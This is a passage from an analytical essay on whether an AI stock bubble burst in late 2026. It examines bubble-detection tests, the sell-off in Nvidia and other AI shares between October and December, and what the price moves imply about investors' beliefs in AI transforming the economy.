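The test would also have been a poor guide to when to sell. It dates the start of the dot-com episode to April 1995, when the Nasdaq had never closed above 1,000. The index bottomed out at 1,114 after the crash, so someone who sold on the test's start date got less than someone who sold at the bottom seven years later. Nvidia's episode ended in September 2024 according to the written results (August according to the charts). The shares reached $147 two months later and $240 two years later. The method allows only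 one episode for each company, so it could not have found a second one at Nvidia before the fall of 2026.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Each company had to pass a threshold that about one ordinary share in ten would pass by chance. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ for each company with a margin of error, only Micron's range lay entirely above 1.

### The warning in August

Andersson and colleagues, giving their own views rather than the ECB's, argued on August 17 that a correction was likely whether or not prices were rational. If investors were overconfident, prices would fall when the confidence faded. Prices would probably fall even if investors were rational because, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors require a higher return once the whole economy depends on AI.

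The second half of this argument goes further than the model, in which only someone who already knows that the technology will succeed would consider a crash likely. Andersson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that people can identify these patterns only with hindsight, and that prices might rise much further before they fall. About half of the steep rises that Greenwood and colleagues studied ended in a crash, so warning of a crash after such a rise is sensible, but the warning would be right only about half the time.

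Shares in Nvidia began to fall seven weeks later. Since both explanations predict a fall, its arrival can't show which of them is right.

### From October 6 to December 4

October was fairly calm. Around October 27 the S&P 500 was about 1% below where it started the month, based on prices in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). Meta was selling new shares at the time. Nvidia bought $3 billion of them, and Meta promised to use more of Nvidia's equipment.

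In the midterm elections on November 3, voters in several places backed limits on new data centres. The Dow rose 3% the next day, but on November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia's shares ended that day 2.6% below their price at the start of the year, although its profits had doubled in twelve months.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive on November 12 amid a scandal over an affair. US officials have accused the woman of having ties to Chinese intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*. The broader market reacted mildly, and at the close on November 13 the S&P 500 was about 3% below its early October level. On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, above the roughly $108.9 billion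 analysts had expected, and its shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public on November 19 at $83 a share, in the largest share offering ever. The price reached $115.10 that day but closed at $88.91 on November 20, when the Nasdaq fell another 5.3%. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, also mentions tightening credit and a Reuters report that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Most of the S&P 500's fall came in the final week.

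Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, and its shares rose 31.5% in a day, according to finanzen.at's *With Jensen Huang Back, Should You Buy Nvidia Before 2027?* (2026). The rise added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, but the recovery didn't last. The next day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the government was preparing higher tariffs, and the government barred one of Nvidia's customers from buying advanced chips. On November 25 the government proposed the tariffs on 14 trading partners, and new figures put inflation at 3.8%, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Anthropic's shares fell to just under $75.

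Prices recovered somewhat over the following week. Reports then emerged on December 4 that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, at about $50 billion a year, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia was also expected to file its quarterly accounts late. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), the S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, down 6% and 12% from October 5. Nvidia's shares were about 42% below their peak.

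### What the news could have changed

News can move AI shares by changing how fast investors expect AI to improve, how much profit they expect companies to make from it, what return they require, or how much they trust a particular company. Only the first directly concerns the technology.

| Date | News | Nvidia's shares that day | What the news could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | Aftermath of votes to limit data centres | −9.3% | Profits, and AI progress if computing power becomes scarce |
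| November 20 | Anthropic's shares slide; report of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts | −14% | Demand for other AI shares; trust in Nvidia |
| November 23 | Huang returns | +31.5% | Trust in Nvidia |
| November 24 | Tariff plans; a customer is blacklisted | −5.9% | Profits; inflation, and through it the required return |
| December 4 | OpenAI's revenue stalls; Nvidia's accounts are late | −7.8% | Profits and expected AI progress; trust in Nvidia |

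Limits on data centres could slow AI down, since better models have usually needed more computing power. They would also make existing data centres more valuable, because competitors would struggle to build more. Yet CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 9.8% on November 5. Investors seem to have cared more about the limits on its growth than about the higher value of its existing data centres, or else they were selling anything connected with AI. The timing is also some evidence that the votes weren't the only cause, because the worst day followed a day of strong gains.

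Some analysts put most of the blame on interest rates. According to The Irish Times, Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG called Huang's return "a sideshow to the real issue", which was that higher rates made it harder to finance AI construction. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI thought it was no coincidence that the trouble came as the Federal Reserve raised rates, but he did not think the increases were the main cause.

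Higher discount rates alone explain little of what happened in November. If investors in Nvidia required a return of 11% a year instead of 10%, and the P/E they expected in ten years fell from 20 to 16.7 as a result, the share would lose 24% of its value. For it to lose 47.5%, the required return would have to rise by about 2.6 percentage points. But the yield on ten-year government bonds was 4.90% on both November 4 and November 24. It fell on November 5, November 25 and December 4, all bad days for AI shares, as investors moved into safer assets.

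Investors could still have demanded a higher premium for risk. Halpenny's argument also applies to profits, because many of Nvidia's customers borrow to buy its chips and will order fewer if lenders charge them more. According to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), OpenAI had committed to spending more than $750 billion on data centres by 2030, and investors doubted its ability to pay for future chips more than they doubted current demand. The same report notes that Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI never became a binding contract, and that Nvidia invested $30 billion instead.

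Anthropic's listing could have lowered the price of other AI shares without making anyone more pessimistic. In Chen's model, people pay extra for listed AI shares as insurance partly because they can't buy into the private AI companies. Once they could buy Anthropic's shares, they had less reason to pay a premium for Nvidia's. Funds may also have sold other AI shares to raise the money to buy Anthropic's. But investors knew the listing was coming, so much of any such drop should have happened before November 19.

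Of the items on the list, the news about OpenAI comes closest to being news about AI itself. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, said the news challenged the assumption that demand for AI grows exponentially. But he thought customers were probably moving elsewhere, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, according to Adevărul's *Lovitură pentru giganții AI*, and its shares rose 4.1% on the day that Nvidia's fell 7.8%. If investors had concluded that AI was less useful than they had thought, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too.

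### Whether a bubble burst

James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal* thinks it plausible that a bubble burst, at least a small one in data centres and their suppliers. Micron's shares almost quadrupled in three months in the spring and then lost more than half their value. Chip shares as a whole doubled and then fell 43%. In South Korea, amateur investors bought memory-chip shares with borrowed money just when prices peaked.

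Mackintosh also compares seven technology companies that went through both falls, including Intel, Oracle, Cisco and Nvidia. Their shares fell by an average of 52% from their 2000 highs to the end of that year, and by 51% from their 2026 highs to late November. The two falls are very similar, though seven companies picked by one columnist are a small sample. In both years investors also moved into duller shares. Utilities and makers of everyday goods gained more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares gained 24% between late April and late November 2026.

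Those who think the long-term case for AI is intact point to growing demand. According to Business Today, Mark Haefele of UBS Global Wealth Management said the fall was not "a signal that the structural AI investment story has broken", because cloud computing was growing and people were using AI more. UBS earns money when its clients invest, so his optimism is not surprising. Nvidia's purchase commitments are better evidence, because Nvidia sees its customers' orders before anyone else does and would lose a great deal of money if they stopped buying. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October.

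Even so, the commitments reflect what Nvidia's managers expected before most of the fall. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest increase mainly to agreements to secure memory chips for several years. Record profits don't settle the question either, because Nasdaq companies were still making money when their shares peaked in March 2000, and their heavy losses came the following year.

The two views are partly compatible, because shares in memory-chip makers may have been far too expensive in June while AI remained as promising as before. Mackintosh himself says it is impossible to know whether a larger AI bubble is deflating. He worries that falling share prices could lead companies to invest less, which would reduce their suppliers' profits and push share prices down further. In Caballero's model, a loss of optimism at that stage can prevent the transformation investors were counting on, so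 the fall could reduce AI's effect on the economy even if the technology was sound.

### Whether investors changed their minds about AI

The AI share in the earlier example is worth $300 if AI transforms the economy and $40 if it doesn't, so a price of $150 implies a 42% chance of transformation. If the share fell by 47.5%, as Nvidia did, the implied chance would drop to 15% in about six weeks. If it then rose by 31.5% on the next trading day, the implied chance would jump to 24%, and the only important news would be Huang's return as chief executive. His return can't have made an AI transformation that much more likely.

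Nvidia's price must therefore depend heavily on things other than beliefs about transformation. Forecasts of AI progress can be used to check how much. People who forecast the arrival of general AI on sites such as Metaculus saw the same news as investors, so if the chance of transformation had really fallen from 42% to 15%, they should have moved their dates to years later between October 6 and November 20. If their dates hardly moved, share prices probably fell because of lower expected profits, higher required returns and distrust of particular companies.

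From the news alone, the second explanation seems more likely. Voters, lenders, regulators and Nvidia's board all gave investors reasons to sell, and until December almost none of the news concerned what AI could do. But if a fall of 47.5% is weak evidence about whether AI will transform the economy, so is a rise of 47.5%. Someone who became more confident in AI as Nvidia's shares rose should have become somewhat less confident as they fell. She could keep some of that added confidence, because even on November 20 the shares cost seven times as much as in January 2023.
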